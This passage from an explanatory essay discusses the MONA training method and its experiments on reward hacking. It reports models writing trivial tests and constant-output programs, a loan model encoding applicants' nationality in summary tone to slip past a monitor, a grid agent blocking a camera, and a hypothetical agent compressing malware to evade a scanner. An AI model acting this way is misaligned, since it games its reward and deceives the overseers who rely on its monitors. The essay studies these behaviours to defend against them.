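| Tests | Score for the tests | Tests the program passes | Credit for writing them, ordinary training | Credit, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 70% | 0.09 + 0.70 = 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.8 | 100% | 0.08 + 1.00 = 1.08 | 0.08 |

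Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because they make the next step easy. MONA favours the thorough ones, if only slightly.

The real results followed this pattern across ten runs of each method. With ordinary training, the model's programs scored higher on its own tests but lower on a separate set of good tests. After about 500 training steps, it answered a sorting problem with ten copies of one test, which used the already sorted list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], and a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it settled on programs that always returned the same value. On the sorting problem, the model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list.

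In the interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan (2025) asked why MONA didn't also lead to trivial tests, since these can be perfectly correct. Lindner, one of MONA's developers, thought the scoring model probably scored thorough tests somewhat higher despite its instructions. His team had not run the experiment with a score for correctness alone. If thorough and trivial tests scored the same, MONA would not train the model toward either. MONA removes the reward for setting up a trick, but the overseer still has to reward good work.

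### Approval that depends on the outcome

The loan experiment shows how easily the benefit can disappear. A model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary.

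With ordinary training, the model learned to write more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones, then base its decisions on the tone. The monitor detected almost none of this. With MONA, the model performed about as well as it could without using nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues then changed the source of the approval. A fixed copy of the model read each summary and made a loan decision, and the summary's approval depended on whether that decision was right. The hidden signal came back, even though each step still earned credit only for its own reward, because that reward now depended on the outcome.

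A third experiment used a grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a second box and then push both in. An agent trained with MONA did not learn to block the camera. Another agent, which always blocked the camera at the start of MONA training, stopped doing so during the training, so the method can remove the behavior as well as prevent it. When training counted rewards over more future steps, agents coped better with an unreliable overseer but also blocked the camera more often.

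Farquhar and colleagues argue that this matters most once overseers can no longer recognise every trick. They imagine an agent that makes money by emailing malicious software, until a scanner detects the software. If developers penalise the agent for what the scanner detects and continue ordinary training, a capable agent may learn to compress the software so that the scanner misses it. They compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Under MONA, an overseer who has never thought about compression has no reason to approve of it, so the agent gains nothing by learning it.

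### Plans the overseer cannot foresee

The same restriction rules out good strategies that the overseer does not understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer judging the move in advance would have rated it poorly, and a program trained on that judgement would probably not have learned it.

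Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss. In Go, winning is what the designer wants, so there is no reason to withhold the result. But when a task's reward is imperfect, the overseer can't tell whether a baffling strategy with a high score is brilliant or a trick. With MONA, the designer gives up the brilliant strategies along with the tricks.

They also argue that the loss is smaller than it appears. Judging a plan is easier than inventing one, and the overseer can ask the agent for an explanation, commission research or set up a prediction market. If the approval for an action equals the reward an expert could expect to earn by taking over after it, the agent can always choose the expert's own action or a better one. It therefore does at least as well as the expert overall, and can do better without surprising people.

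Each kind of help has a weakness. An agent can learn to give persuasive explanations. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might spot the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high score without ever mentioning that the score was undeserved.

Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for present systems, because developers can usually detect and correct reward hacking in them. That seems right for coding agents working on ordinary programs, where a good set of hidden tests takes little effort and catches a lot. For much more capable agents, the choice depends on whether the strategies an overseer can't follow are more often brilliant or harmful. Experiments with two-step tasks and a small grid cannot settle that.

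An agent can also fool its overseer within one step. Filan cites an example from the researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI writes the opening of a book and the overseer imagines the finished book selling well, without realising that it will be propaganda. The overseer's approval then rewards a harmful long-term plan. In a simpler case, from the coding experiment, some programs just listed the expected answer to each test. The length penalty discouraged this, but MONA itself does not. Lindner replies that a single step gives an agent less room for tricks than a long sequence does, and that people can judge it more easily.

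MONA withholds later results from the reward, but the agent can still see what its earlier actions did at each step. If the Gemini CLI agent were trained this way, it could list the new folder after `mkdir`, find it missing and change its plan. The overseer would reward the decision to look because looking was sensible, without waiting to learn whether the files survived.

But an overseer who didn't know that the Windows `move` command can rename a file might approve the original commands, and training would never penalize those commands for the lost files. Telling the overseer about such accidents would help, but the more closely approval follows the agent's results, the closer MONA comes to ordinary reinforcement learning. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces the grid experiment, describes choosing a point between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning as an open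 problem.
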